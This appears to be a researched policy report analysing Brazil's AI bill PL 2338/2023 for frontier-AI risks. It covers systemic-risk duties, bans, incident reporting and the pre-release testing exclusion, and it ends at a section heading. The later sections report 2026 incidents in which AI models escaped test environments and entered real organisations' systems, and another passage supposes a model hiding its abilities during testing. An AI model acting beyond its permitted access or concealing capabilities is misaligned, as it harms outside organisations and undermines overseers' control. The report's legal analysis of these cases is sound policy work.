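# Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 and frontier AI safety

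## The bill, its rights and its risk categories

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. Bill 2338 of 2023, or PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill"), would create one. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed it in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended text on 10 December 2024. Two years later, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not voted on it. The bill would give rights to people affected by AI systems, ban some uses of AI, impose heavier duties on others, and set up a network of regulators to enforce the rules.

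The drafters of PL 2338/2023 had mostly everyday automated decisions in mind, in credit, hiring, welfare benefits and policing. Researchers associate the most advanced general-purpose systems with different dangers, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. How far the bill covers these dangers depends on rules that its drafters designed for other problems.

### From the commission of jurists to the Senate vote

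In February 2022, the Senate had three AI bills before it, one of which (PL 21/2020) the Chamber had already approved. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of jurists that month to draft a single replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report and the draft. The commission heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written submissions and had the Senate's research staff study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. It delivered its draft on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco based PL 2338/2023 on it. He recounts this history in the bill's written justification, which appears in English in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an archive copy of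 the filed text.

A temporary Senate committee on AI then reworked the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The fullest account of that stage is *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), written for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that contributed to the jurists' draft and campaigned for the law. It describes disputes over copyright, protections for workers, online speech and the choice of regulator, but none over catastrophic accidents. In late November 2024, Gomes softened the duties for high-risk systems and, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, dropped provisions on mass layoffs.

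The committee approved its text unanimously on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Four senators (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) voted against it in the full chamber, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), though some later press accounts, among them Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), call the Senate vote unanimous. The same vote archived seven other AI bills, including the one the Chamber of Deputies had passed. The Senate forwarded PL 2338 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and the deputies are now reviewing it as the replacement for their own bill.

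The bill has two main versions, the one Pacheco filed in May 2023 (the filed text) and the amended one of December 2024 (the Senate text). They differ on basic points, such as who may demand an explanation. Zanatta and Rielli describe the committee's text of 5 December. Their description also applies to the Senate text because, according to the Senate's record, the plenary adopted the committee's text with only a wording adjustment to Article 44.

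### What Pacheco said the bill was for

Pacheco's justification gives the bill a "double objective". The first aim is to protect the people whom AI systems already affect daily, whom he calls "the most vulnerable link". His examples range from content recommendation and targeted advertising to decisions about eligibility for credit and public programmes. The second aim is to give companies legal certainty, so that they know in advance what the law requires of them and which authority would supervise them. He starts from the premise that there is no trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and creating new value chains.

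FIEMG (2025), the industrial federation of the state of Minas Gerais, also describes the lack of a specific AI law as a source of legal uncertainty for business. But Jornal Empresas & Negócios argued in May 2026 that the bill could create unpredictability instead of the predictability it promises if the Chamber left the text unchanged. Neither discusses extreme harm. Nor does Pacheco's justification, which predicts "even more profound economic and social changes" from AI but does not describe a disaster that AI might cause.

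### Rights for everyone, and further rights for some

Lawyers call the bill "rights-based" because it gives legal claims to people affected by AI systems, as well as placing duties on companies. Under the filed text, they can pursue those claims before administrative bodies or in court, individually or as a group.

The filed text has a single list of six rights. Anyone whom an AI system affects has a right to information about the interaction, to an explanation of the result, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. People may also contest a decision and call for human involvement when it has legal effects or weighs heavily on their interests. The Senate split this list in two. In the Senate text, as Zanatta and Rielli set it out, everyone keeps three rights whatever the system's level of risk:

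- information, including the fact that the interaction is automated
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- non-discrimination, including the correction of unlawful bias

Only people affected by high-risk systems now have the rights to explanation, contestation and human review. The Senate text also adds limits to these rights. Trade secrets may restrict an explanation, and companies need to honour the rights only as far as the state of the art allows, though they must always take effective and proportionate measures.

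Suppose a bank's scoring model turns down a loan applicant. Under the filed text, the bank must have told her beforehand that the process was automated, what kinds of personal data it used and what part humans played. She can then ask, free of charge, for the criteria and main factors behind the refusal. The bank has fifteen days to answer and may extend that once by another fifteen. She can contest the result if it rests on outdated data or a statistically unreliable method, and she can ask for a person to review it. If human review is impossible, the bank must find another effective way to re-examine her case.

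Her position under the Senate text is less clear. Article 17 of the filed text listed credit rating as a high-risk use, but the high-risk list that Zanatta and Rielli give for the later version omits it. The nearest entry covers systems that determine access to public and private services "deemed essential", and a regulator or a court would have to decide whether a consumer loan qualifies. If it does not, the bill itself would not entitle her to the reasons for the decision, but she would still have the right to know that a machine was involved, protection against discrimination and her existing rights under the 2018 data protection law.

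All of this works best where a system makes a decision about an identifiable person, and it fits advanced AI less well. If a chatbot helped someone design a pathogen, the victims would have had no dealings with the system and no decision to contest, so any protection in advance would have to come from other parts of the bill.

### Risk categories that follow use

Companies' duties under the bill vary with risk. Zanatta and Rielli report that much of the private sector lobbied during 2021 and 2022 for a law of general principles with no risk rules. The bill nonetheless kept the jurists' graded structure, which has three levels. It bans systems of excessive risk, including tools for social scoring by the state and autonomous weapons. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assists medical diagnosis or helps run a power grid, are legal but carry extra duties. All other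 systems fall into a residual group with lighter obligations.

A company determines its system's risk category through a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment done before the system goes on the market or into use. The filed text required this assessment for every system, while the Senate text generally makes it optional and lets companies that do it use the result as evidence of compliance. High-risk systems also require an algorithmic impact assessment, a fuller study of their effects on fundamental rights and of measures to reduce harm. Its conclusions become public, except for trade secrets.

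The bill categorizes a system mainly by its use. A crude program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable language model that only drafts advertising copy is not, though it becomes high-risk if an employer uses it to sort CVs. The filed text applied this logic even to general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, including some they weren't designed for. Their providers had to list the intended applications in the preliminary assessment and check them against the high-risk list. The Senate text lets the authorities add to that list, but they can add only uses. It also has separate rules for general-purpose and generative systems that pose what it calls systemic risk.

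Classifying AI systems by use makes sense for lending or medical diagnosis, where the setting largely determines who could be hurt and how badly. It gives less guidance on a model whose danger comes from the range of things it can do, including things its developer never intended.

People who work on the safety of advanced AI usually start from capability instead. They use the following terms, none of which appears in the filed text. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage, for example from AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI systems. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Developers can estimate it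 before a model is finished, and it gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. Some laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

### Who would enforce it

Pacheco's version left the choice of regulator to the executive branch. During 2024 the senators dropped the idea of one central authority and designed a network, the National System for Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance (SIA). Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate it. Existing sector regulators, including the Central Bank, the health regulator Anvisa and the telecommunications regulator Anatel, would apply the law in their own fields. The system would also include a council for cooperation between regulators and a committee of scientists and specialists. Zanatta and Rielli contrast this network with the European Union's more centralised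 AI Office.

The ANPD would also make rules for activities that no sector regulator covers. Developers of general-purpose models fall outside regulated sectors such as banking and aviation, so in practice they would probably deal with the ANPD.

Fines under the Senate-passed bill go up to R$50 million, which The Rio Times converts to about $8.9 million. The filed text caps the fine for one infraction at 2% of the company's group revenue in Brazil, after taxes, or R$50 million, whichever is lower, so the maximum fine stops rising once revenue reaches R$2.5 billion. The filed text also lets the authority suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently, which looks more serious for the largest AI developers.

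The enforcement chapter is open to constitutional challenge. In Brazil only the president may propose a law that creates federal executive bodies, and a senator proposed PL 2338/2023. A court could strike down the provisions on the SIA for that reason alone. In December 2025 the president therefore sent Congress a companion bill that creates the SIA, and the Chamber is considering the two bills together.

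### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee. The committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), names Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules hearings, then a report, then debate and a vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

The report has taken longer. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing it, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The Senate's agreement matters because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the senators,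 who decide whether to accept the changes. By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

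In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a newspaper column of 23 November, Leitão (2026) described the bill as still stalled after the elections and blamed a group of deputies allied with the large technology platforms. He argued that the companies want to delay the vote for as long as they can and, once delay stops working, to strip the bill of its substance and leave its subjects to later regulation. Leitão writes as a critic of the platforms, but the year's repeated postponements fit his account of the delay.

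The same deputies had been holding up a bill on competition in digital markets. The Chamber approved that bill in early December and sent it to the Senate, according to Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*. Headlines that week about the "regulation of big tech" in Brazil refer to the competition bill, and PL 2338/2023 was not part of the vote.

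## The rules for general-purpose models and the meaning of systemic risk

The Senate text classifies AI systems by how they are used, except in a short section on general-purpose and generative AI (Articles 29 to 33). Most duties in that section apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", so the meaning of that term determines much of what the bill would require of frontier developers.

### From a principle to a definition

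The bill as Pacheco filed it contained very little on general-purpose models or systemic risk. It mentioned systemic risks only in a general principle, Article 3, XI, which calls for "prevention, precaution and mitigation of systemic risks" in AGORA's English copy. The principle covered risks from intentional or unintentional uses of AI and from unforeseen effects, but the bill did not define systemic risks. It mentioned general-purpose systems only in Article 13, §1, which required listing a system's intended applications.

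Senators removed the word "systemic" from the principle, which now covers "risks and harms" in general. They also dropped the phrase about intentional uses and unforeseen effects. That was a loss for frontier safety, because deliberate misuse and unexpected behaviour are two of the main ways an advanced model could cause a disaster.

The term "systemic risk" returned in November 2024 with a different purpose: to reduce the number of general-purpose models that carry additional duties. *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes's supplementary report to the committee on 28 November, lists the term among the changes to the draft and calls it a "filter" for those duties. The report presents the new draft as "even more pro-innovation" and contrasts it with Europe's precautionary approach. Its explanation of the changes does not mention weapons, accidents or loss of control.

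Article 4, XXX defines systemic risk as "potential negative adverse effects" of a general-purpose and generative AI system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". This wording and the article numbers of the general-purpose rules come from the committee text that Gomes set out in a second *Complementação de Voto*, dated 3 December 2024. The definition reached the Chamber unchanged. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a set of proposed amendments, quotes it as the current text.

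### One model on its way to release

Suppose a company has trained a language model that can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs. It plans to sell access in Brazil and let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The bill hardly applies to the model before release, because most research and testing at that stage fall outside its scope.

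Before release, the company must carry out a preliminary assessment to identify the model's expected levels of risk, "including potential systemic risk" (Article 29). The assessment is optional for other systems (Article 12). Gomes made it optional in November, in partial response to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli that mainly concerned health care.

The company must consider the uses it can reasonably expect, along with the criteria for high-risk systems. Article 29 cites the wrong section for those criteria, which are in Article 15. They include how reversible the harm would be, how hard the system is to supervise, and whether it has a high potential for "systemic" harm, such as harm to cybersecurity. The filed text also listed the scale of deployment, measured by the number of people affected and the geographical reach. Gomes removed that criterion, arguing that most AI systems use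 large volumes of data, though the volume of data a system uses is different from the number of people it affects.

If the company finds no systemic risk, it can release the model without meeting Article 30. If it does find one, it must do seven things before commercial release:

- describe the model
- document its tests and analyses, in order to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, "as appropriate and technically feasible"
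- document the risks that remain after development and that it cannot mitigate
- use only lawfully obtained data, under suitable data governance
- publish a summary of the training data
- design the model to use less energy and fewer resources
- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand

Only the second and third items deal directly with dangerous behaviour, and both are duties to document. Article 30 does not name a test the company must run, set a result the model must reach or require an outside evaluation. If the company never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, the ANPD could object that this risk was reasonably foreseeable, but the company could answer that it had documented every test it ran. The company also has no standing duty to send these documents to the regulator, whereas Article 25 requires developers of high-risk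 systems to share their assessments.

Article 30 applies to models released under free and open-source licences as well as to models offered through an online service, so releasing the weights does not exempt a company. However, the duties apply before release "for commercial purposes", so a developer that gives a model away for research might argue that they never apply. Article 1 also requires the regulators to create simplified regimes for "open and free standards and formats", except those they consider high-risk. A model can pose systemic risk without being high-risk, so an open model that poses systemic risk might qualify for lighter treatment if the regulators read "standards and formats" to include models.

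After release, Article 32 requires the company to cooperate with businesses that build services on its model, for as long as it supports them, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. This duty applies whether or not the model poses systemic risk. In December, Gomes limited the duty by adding the words "to the extent of their participation". If one of those businesses substantially modifies the model or changes its purpose, Article 18 treats that business as a developer too. A firm that retrained the downloaded weights to remove their safeguards could therefore acquire duties of its own, but the regulator would have to find the firm to enforce them.

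### Who decides that a risk is systemic

The developer decides first, and it has some reason to answer no, since that spares it all seven requirements. The summary of training data is probably a stronger deterrent than the safety paperwork, because it could help authors and publishers bring copyright claims. Large developers already publish similar safety documents.

Regulators can demand to see a preliminary assessment, subject to trade secrets. Article 12 also lets the ANPD reclassify a system, after giving notice and hearing the company's defence, and order an algorithmic impact assessment. This power probably extends to systemic risk, though the bill is less clear on that point. Article 29 treats systemic risk as one of the "levels of risk" that a preliminary assessment identifies, and a power to correct the assessment should cover everything in it. A company could object that Article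 12 is in the chapter on excessive-risk and high-risk systems, which has no category for systemic risk. Even if the ANPD won that dispute, the developer could have had the model on sale long before the ruling, because Articles 29 and 30 do not require official approval before release.

Article 13, §4 of the filed text provided for penalties if a company's preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful. The corresponding article of the committee text has no such provision, so the ANPD would have to rely on the general penalties for breaking the law.

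Article 33 expressly allows the ANPD, together with the other regulators, to simplify or waive the duties in the section, according to the risk and the state of the art. The section contains no matching power to add duties when models become more dangerous. The ANPD might be able to rely on its general authority over activities that have no sector regulator, but a developer could challenge that in court.

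Codes of practice are an easier way to raise the standard. Developers may write and join them to show that they comply with Article 30, and the ANPD approves codes for general-purpose systems. A good code could list dangerous capabilities and the tests for each. However, joining is voluntary, and the ANPD would be approving rules that the industry had proposed.

### A risk with no remedy

The third requirement in Article 30 is that a company document the risks it cannot mitigate. Suppose the company's tests show that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and that users can get around every safeguard the company has tried. The company must document this risk, but Article 30 does not require it to delay release, restrict access or warn anyone. The company could put the model's weights online and still meet all seven of the article's requirements.

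Article 23 of the same bill does require public bodies, and companies that run public services, to stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the impact assessment. A city hall would therefore have to stop using an AI system for benefits if it could not correct the system's bias, while Article 30 would let a developer release a model with a known and much larger danger.

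The ANPD could still argue that the company had breached Article 17, which requires everyone who develops, distributes or uses AI to guarantee the safety of their systems, under rules that have not yet been written. But it would first have to learn of the risk, and the record of that risk would be in the company's own files.

### Two readings of the definition

The definition refers to effects on "fundamental rights" but does not mention deaths, public safety or national security. Lawyers could read it in two ways.

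On a broad reading, an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack would count because it would deprive people of their lives. Brazil's Constitution protects life and security in Article 5 and lists health among the social rights in Article 6, and the bill's phrase "individual and social fundamental rights" covers both groups. Other parts of the bill support this reading. Article 13 bans systems that manipulate people into harming "health, safety or other fundamental rights", which treats health and safety as fundamental rights. Article 15 gives cybersecurity as an example of an area open to systemic harm, so "systemic" is not limited to discrimination or privacy.

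On a narrow reading, the section is about discrimination, privacy, distorted information and similar harms. Supporters of this reading could point to Article 42, on serious incidents, which lists "serious violations of fundamental rights" separately from danger to life, failures of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. If fundamental rights already included life, the list would be partly redundant. They could also point to Article 30, which gives more space to lawful data, a training summary and energy use than to testing. Article 29 also directs the developer to expected uses, and building weapons is not an expected use of a chatbot. When the drafters wanted to cover misuse, they did so explicitly, as in Article 8, which requires human supervision of high-risk systems to address "reasonably foreseeable" misuse.

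The text better supports the broad reading. Article 13 directly describes health and safety as fundamental rights. The overlap in Article 42 proves little, because drafters often add overlapping items to make sure a list is complete. The argument from expected uses is stronger, but Article 29 requires the developer to consider those uses without limiting the assessment to them, and a definition based on "potential" effects does not depend on the intended uses.

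The choice of reading may affect what developers test for more than which models qualify. A leading model with millions of users could easily have a significant impact on privacy or equality, so it would probably pose systemic risk on either reading. Its developer would have to document tests for "reasonably foreseeable risks", a phrase not expressly limited to fundamental rights. On the narrow reading, the developer could say that tests for bias and data leaks were enough, while on the broad one the ANPD could also expect tests of whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks.

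Loss of control fits the definition less clearly. If a model escaped its developer's supervision and damaged a hospital's computers, the harm to patients would affect fundamental rights. But a model that only hid its abilities during testing would not yet have harmed anyone. The ANPD would have to argue that this behaviour made later harm likely enough to count as a potential effect, and the definition does not specify how likely the harm must be.

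The bill's definition of systemic risk does not refer to scale or capability. A small image generator that people use to make sexual images of their classmates could have a significant impact on fundamental rights, and so could pose systemic risk. The European Union's definition covers only the most capable general-purpose models. Brazil's could include weaker ones, and a developer could still argue that a dangerous frontier model falls outside it.

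### The bargaining in the Senate

Senator Alessandro Vieira secured most of the additions to the section. Gomes accepted Vieira's amendment 14, which extended Article 30's duties for general-purpose systems to generative ones. He also accepted parts of amendments 15 and 16, which led to an explanation of the abbreviation API (the interface through which one program uses another) and to the requirement for intelligible technical documentation.

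The bill refers to "general-purpose and generative" systems, which could mean that a system must be both. Gomes described Amendment 14 as including generative systems "also", so the more natural reading is that either kind is enough. Even then, the section might not cover some specialised models with serious risks. A model built only to design proteins, for example, is not general-purpose. The bill defines generative AI by its output of text, images, audio, video or software code, so a regulator would have to decide whether a protein sequence counts as text.

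Other senators proposed limiting the section's duties to high-risk systems, in amendments 163 and 164 from Mecias de Jesus, 184 from Izalci Lucas and 198 from Laércio Oliveira. Gomes rejected all four, saying the text already clearly covered general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk. This was the most important decision of the December round for frontier models. Under the amendments, the developer of a powerful model that only answered questions would have had no duties under this section until someone used the model for a listed high-risk purpose. With the amendments rejected, a developer may have to comply because of what its model could do to people's rights, whatever the model's official purpose.

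Opponents of another rule, Article 31, had more success. It required developers of generative AI, before commercial release, to adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. They also had to produce evidence of those measures if regulators asked for it in a formal proceeding. This duty was stronger than any in Article 30, because developers had to reduce risks as well as record them, and it applied whether or not a model posed systemic risk.

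Senator Marcos Rogério, the leader of the opposition, asked for the removal of Article 31 in amendment 153. Gomes partly met this request on 3 December by taking the systems of internet platforms off the high-risk list, but he kept the article. A further deal followed before the bill reached the full Senate. According to Brasil de Fato, Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, told reporters that the rapporteur had agreed to drop a "somewhat confusing" provision for the sake of unity and that the principle of information integrity was safe. Rogério said that his concern had been freedom of expression. Rodrigues did not name the provision, but the description fits Article 31, which Rogério had wanted removed. If that article was dropped, Articles 32 and 33 may have lower numbers in the version that went to the Chamber.

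Neither senator's remarks were about dangerous capabilities. Under the broad reading of fundamental rights, Article 31 would have required developers to mitigate the risk that a generative model might help someone kill people. The article appears to have been dropped because its list of risks included information integrity, which the opposition associated with censorship.

### What the Chamber might change

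The deputies have not settled whether to keep rules for models. Data Privacy Brasil's summary of the 2025 hearings lists the choice between regulating foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) and regulating systems as an open question. One speaker compared a model to an engine and a system to a car. If the deputies decided to regulate only systems, Articles 29 and 30 would lose much of their purpose, and the developer of a general-purpose model might have few duties until another company built a product on it.

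The organisation's proposals to the Chamber leave the definition of systemic risk unchanged. They add definitions for data governance and related subjects, but general-purpose models are not among the seven topics listed at the start. So one of the bill's most active supporters did little to press for a change to the definition.

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, has shown more interest in advanced AI. According to *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (Borges, 2026), he told a conference in Brasília on 11 November 2026 that leaders of large AI companies were worried about rapid development and the "risk of loss of control". He also argued that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology and that the rules need flexible mechanisms for frequent updates.

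The rapporteur's critics expect flexibility to mean weaker duties. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused him of working to empty the AI bill of content while supporting tax breaks for data centres (Prado, 2026, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*). The rapporteur's two remarks in Brasília could also lead to a stronger law if the Chamber let the ANPD update the meaning of systemic risk and add tests as models improve. Article 33 already allows the regulator to simplify or waive duties.

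## Other provisions that could apply to severe harm

A developer whose model poses no systemic risk must still comply with the rest of the bill. Several other provisions mention dangers that Article 30 does not, including autonomous weapons, risk to life and the interruption of critical infrastructure. These provisions cover both specialised and general-purpose systems, but most depend on what the system is used for.

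Articles 12 to 14 reached the Chamber almost unchanged from the committee text of 3 December 2024. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing from an alliance of more than fifty civil-society groups, reproduces the Chamber's wording. The other articles below follow the committee's wording.

### Banned uses

Article 13 bans the development, deployment and use of certain AI systems. One item covers systems "with the purpose of" inducing people to act in ways that damage their own or someone else's health, safety or other fundamental rights. The next covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities for the same purpose.

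Zanatta and Rielli read these items broadly. They think the ban would forbid the sale of an app that helps young people make harmful chemicals at home, such as drugs from household cleaning products. If they are right, the ban might also apply to a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent.

Their reading fits an app built for this purpose. A company that marketed home drug-making to teenagers would be encouraging them to harm themselves, and the bill's definition of vulnerability mentions adolescents. Because the item on vulnerabilities covers systems with "the objective or the effect" of inducing harm, the authorities would not have to show that the company wanted its users to get hurt, but they would have to show that it meant to exploit them.

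The reading does not extend to a general chatbot that gives out the same recipe. The chatbot's purpose is to answer questions of every kind, and a user who asks for the recipe already wants to make the drug, so the chatbot helps without inducing anything. The same applies to a terrorist who asks about pathogens. The drafters could have covered help as they did in another item of Article 13, which bans systems whose purpose is to enable the production or facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material. The article has no equivalent for biological weapons, explosives or malicious software.

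Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to delete the phrase "with the purpose of". It argues that intent is hard to prove, and that the current text allows tools that generate child abuse material as long as nobody created them for that purpose. Its amendment would do less about weapons, because its new version of the inducement ban applies only to systems that use "subliminal techniques", and a chatbot that openly lists the steps of a chemical synthesis does not use any.

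The first paragraph of Article 13 may matter more for general-purpose models. It requires developers to adopt measures to curb the use of their systems for the banned purposes. The article already bans systems built for those purposes, so this paragraph makes sense only if it also covers what users do with other systems, though a developer might dispute that. On that reading, the developer of a chatbot would have to act against people who use it to push others towards suicide or violence, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The duty covers only the banned purposes, so it does not require safeguards against help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The paragraph also does not specify how well the measures must work.

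### Autonomous weapons

Article 13 also bans autonomous weapons, which Article 4 defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. But Article 1 exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence from the bill. The ban therefore leaves out the armed forces, the most likely buyers, and mainly affects police forces, security companies and criminals. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to take measures to stop customers from using their models to build such weapons.

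Data Privacy Brasil proposes making the defence exclusion subject to due process and to the bill's principles and foundations, as the data protection law does. Those principles include effective human supervision but not the ban on autonomous weapons, so the armed forces could probably still use them.

The definition does not mention physical force. A lawyer could argue that an AI agent that picks target computers and breaks into them is an autonomous weapon, but a court would first have to accept that software can be a weapon.

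### High-risk uses

The high-risk list in Article 14 includes AI used as a safety device in managing critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water supply or the electricity grid. The entry applies only if there is a relevant risk to people's physical safety and of an interruption to essential services, and the AI is decisive for the outcome. It probably covers software that shuts down an overloaded substation but not software that only forecasts demand. It doesn't cover an AI agent that attacks the grid from outside, because the attacker isn't using the agent as a safety device.

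Developers of high-risk systems must test for "appropriate levels of safety", keep records and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Under Article 25, a company that learns after release of an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights must immediately tell the regulator and the other companies in the supply chain. The paragraph containing this duty refers to AI companies in general, but Article 25 is about high-risk systems, so a chatbot developer could argue that the duty does not apply.

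Article 15 lets the regulators add uses to the high-risk list. Its criteria, which also guide the assessment of general-purpose models, include significant risks to human health and systemic harm to cybersecurity (item VII). Regulators could use item VII to list AI agents that find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The developers and users of those agents would then have to meet the high-risk duties. A coding assistant with the same capabilities would stay off the list until a customer used it for that purpose.

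Adding to the list would be slow, because Article 16 first requires public participation and an analysis of the regulatory impact. The regulators must also plan a transition period and avoid excessive burdens. Gomes defended an open list, arguing that a closed one would make the rules static, but in December he also added a duty to hear the affected industries, to limit the regulators' discretion.

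Another ground in Article 15, item X, is risk to the integrity of information. This item may be the "somewhat confusing" provision that the senators dropped in their final deal, in which case Article 31, the other candidate, survived. Deleting Article 31 would normally have renumbered Article 34, but the Chamber's version of Article 12 still cites Article 34 for conformity assessments, as the committee's version did. If Article 31 did survive, its duty to mitigate foreseeable risks would still apply to developers of generative AI.

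### Serious incidents and civil liability

Article 42 comes closest to covering what people usually think of as an AI disaster. It requires developers, distributors and deployers to report serious security incidents, including those that involve risk to life, the interruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment. This duty applies even if the system is not high-risk and does not pose systemic risk. After a report, the regulator can order the company to reverse or limit the effects of the incident.

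However, no report is due until the regulator has set a deadline and criteria for what counts as serious. Article 46 requires the ANPD to issue binding rules on the procedure but gives no date. If the rules took two years, a company could leave a fatal accident unreported during that time without breaching Article 42. Senator Marcos Rogério's amendment 154 would have narrowed the article only by deleting its references to fundamental rights, information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process, and Gomes rejected it.

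Victims could also sue. Articles 35 and 36 leave existing law in place, so the Consumer Defence Code applies to harm in consumer relations and the Civil Code applies to other cases. In Civil Code cases, judges must take into account the system's level of autonomy and its level of risk under the bill. Article 37 helps victims most, because it shifts the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof excessively hard.

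A lawsuit could cost the largest companies more than a regulator's fine, because the bill caps fines but includes full compensation for damage among its principles. However, compensation comes after the harm, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any developer can pay.

### Testing before release

The bill does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service (Article 1, §1). Other laws still apply at that stage, including those on consumer protection, personal data, the environment and copyright. Testing "in real conditions" is an exception and must comply with the bill, which does not define the phrase.

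Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted a wider exemption for scientific research and development, but Gomes refused because he considered the existing one broad enough. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which wants stricter rules elsewhere, tries to reassure industry by arguing that a compulsory preliminary assessment would not slow innovation, since the law would not cover research anyway. Neither Gomes nor the coalition addresses the possibility that a test could itself harm people not involved in it.

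Tests did this in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The instructions for these tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

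### If the developer had been in Brazil

All four incidents happened in Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. If the company had run these evaluations in Brazil with the bill in force, the exclusion would have covered them unless they counted as testing in real conditions.

The ANPD could argue that the models were acting on other people's computers, so the conditions were real regardless of what the company believed, and that the exception exists to protect outsiders. The company could answer that "testing in real conditions" means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that it could hardly have followed rules for a trial it did not know it was running. This argument is stronger for duties that come before a test, such as an assessment, than for a duty to report, which the company could meet as soon as it discovered the error.

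A test by the UK AI Security Institute would be an easier case. The institute deliberately gave the model access to the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so it could not easily describe the conditions as simulated. It ran the test 122 times with agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

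The European Union faces the same problem. Its AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before release, with an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry into the two companies in October. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

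The European Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition favours the companies, because they had not planned any such trial. Brazil's bill does not define the term, so the ANPD would be freer to count accidents as testing.

Even if the ANPD won that argument, few of the bill's duties would help. The tests were meant to measure the models' hacking skills, a purpose Article 13 does not ban. Cybersecurity testing is not on the high-risk list, and regulators would have had to add it beforehand. One of the models was for internal research, so the company might deny being its "developer", a term the bill limits to those who plan to market a system or use it in a service. The company would probably still count as a deployer, since that term covers anyone who uses a system for their own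 benefit.

Article 42 fits best. Anthropic's reports do not describe any danger to life or interruption of infrastructure, but the article's list of serious incidents is not exhaustive, so a break-in at a company could qualify if the regulator's criteria allowed it. Compulsory reporting would have been useful, because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic wrote to all three affected organisations within three days of identifying the incidents, but the earliest of those intrusions dated from April. The fourth case, which it found in August, dated from January. Article 42 would not have shortened these delays, because it does not require companies to search their records for missed incidents.

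### If only the victim had been in Brazil

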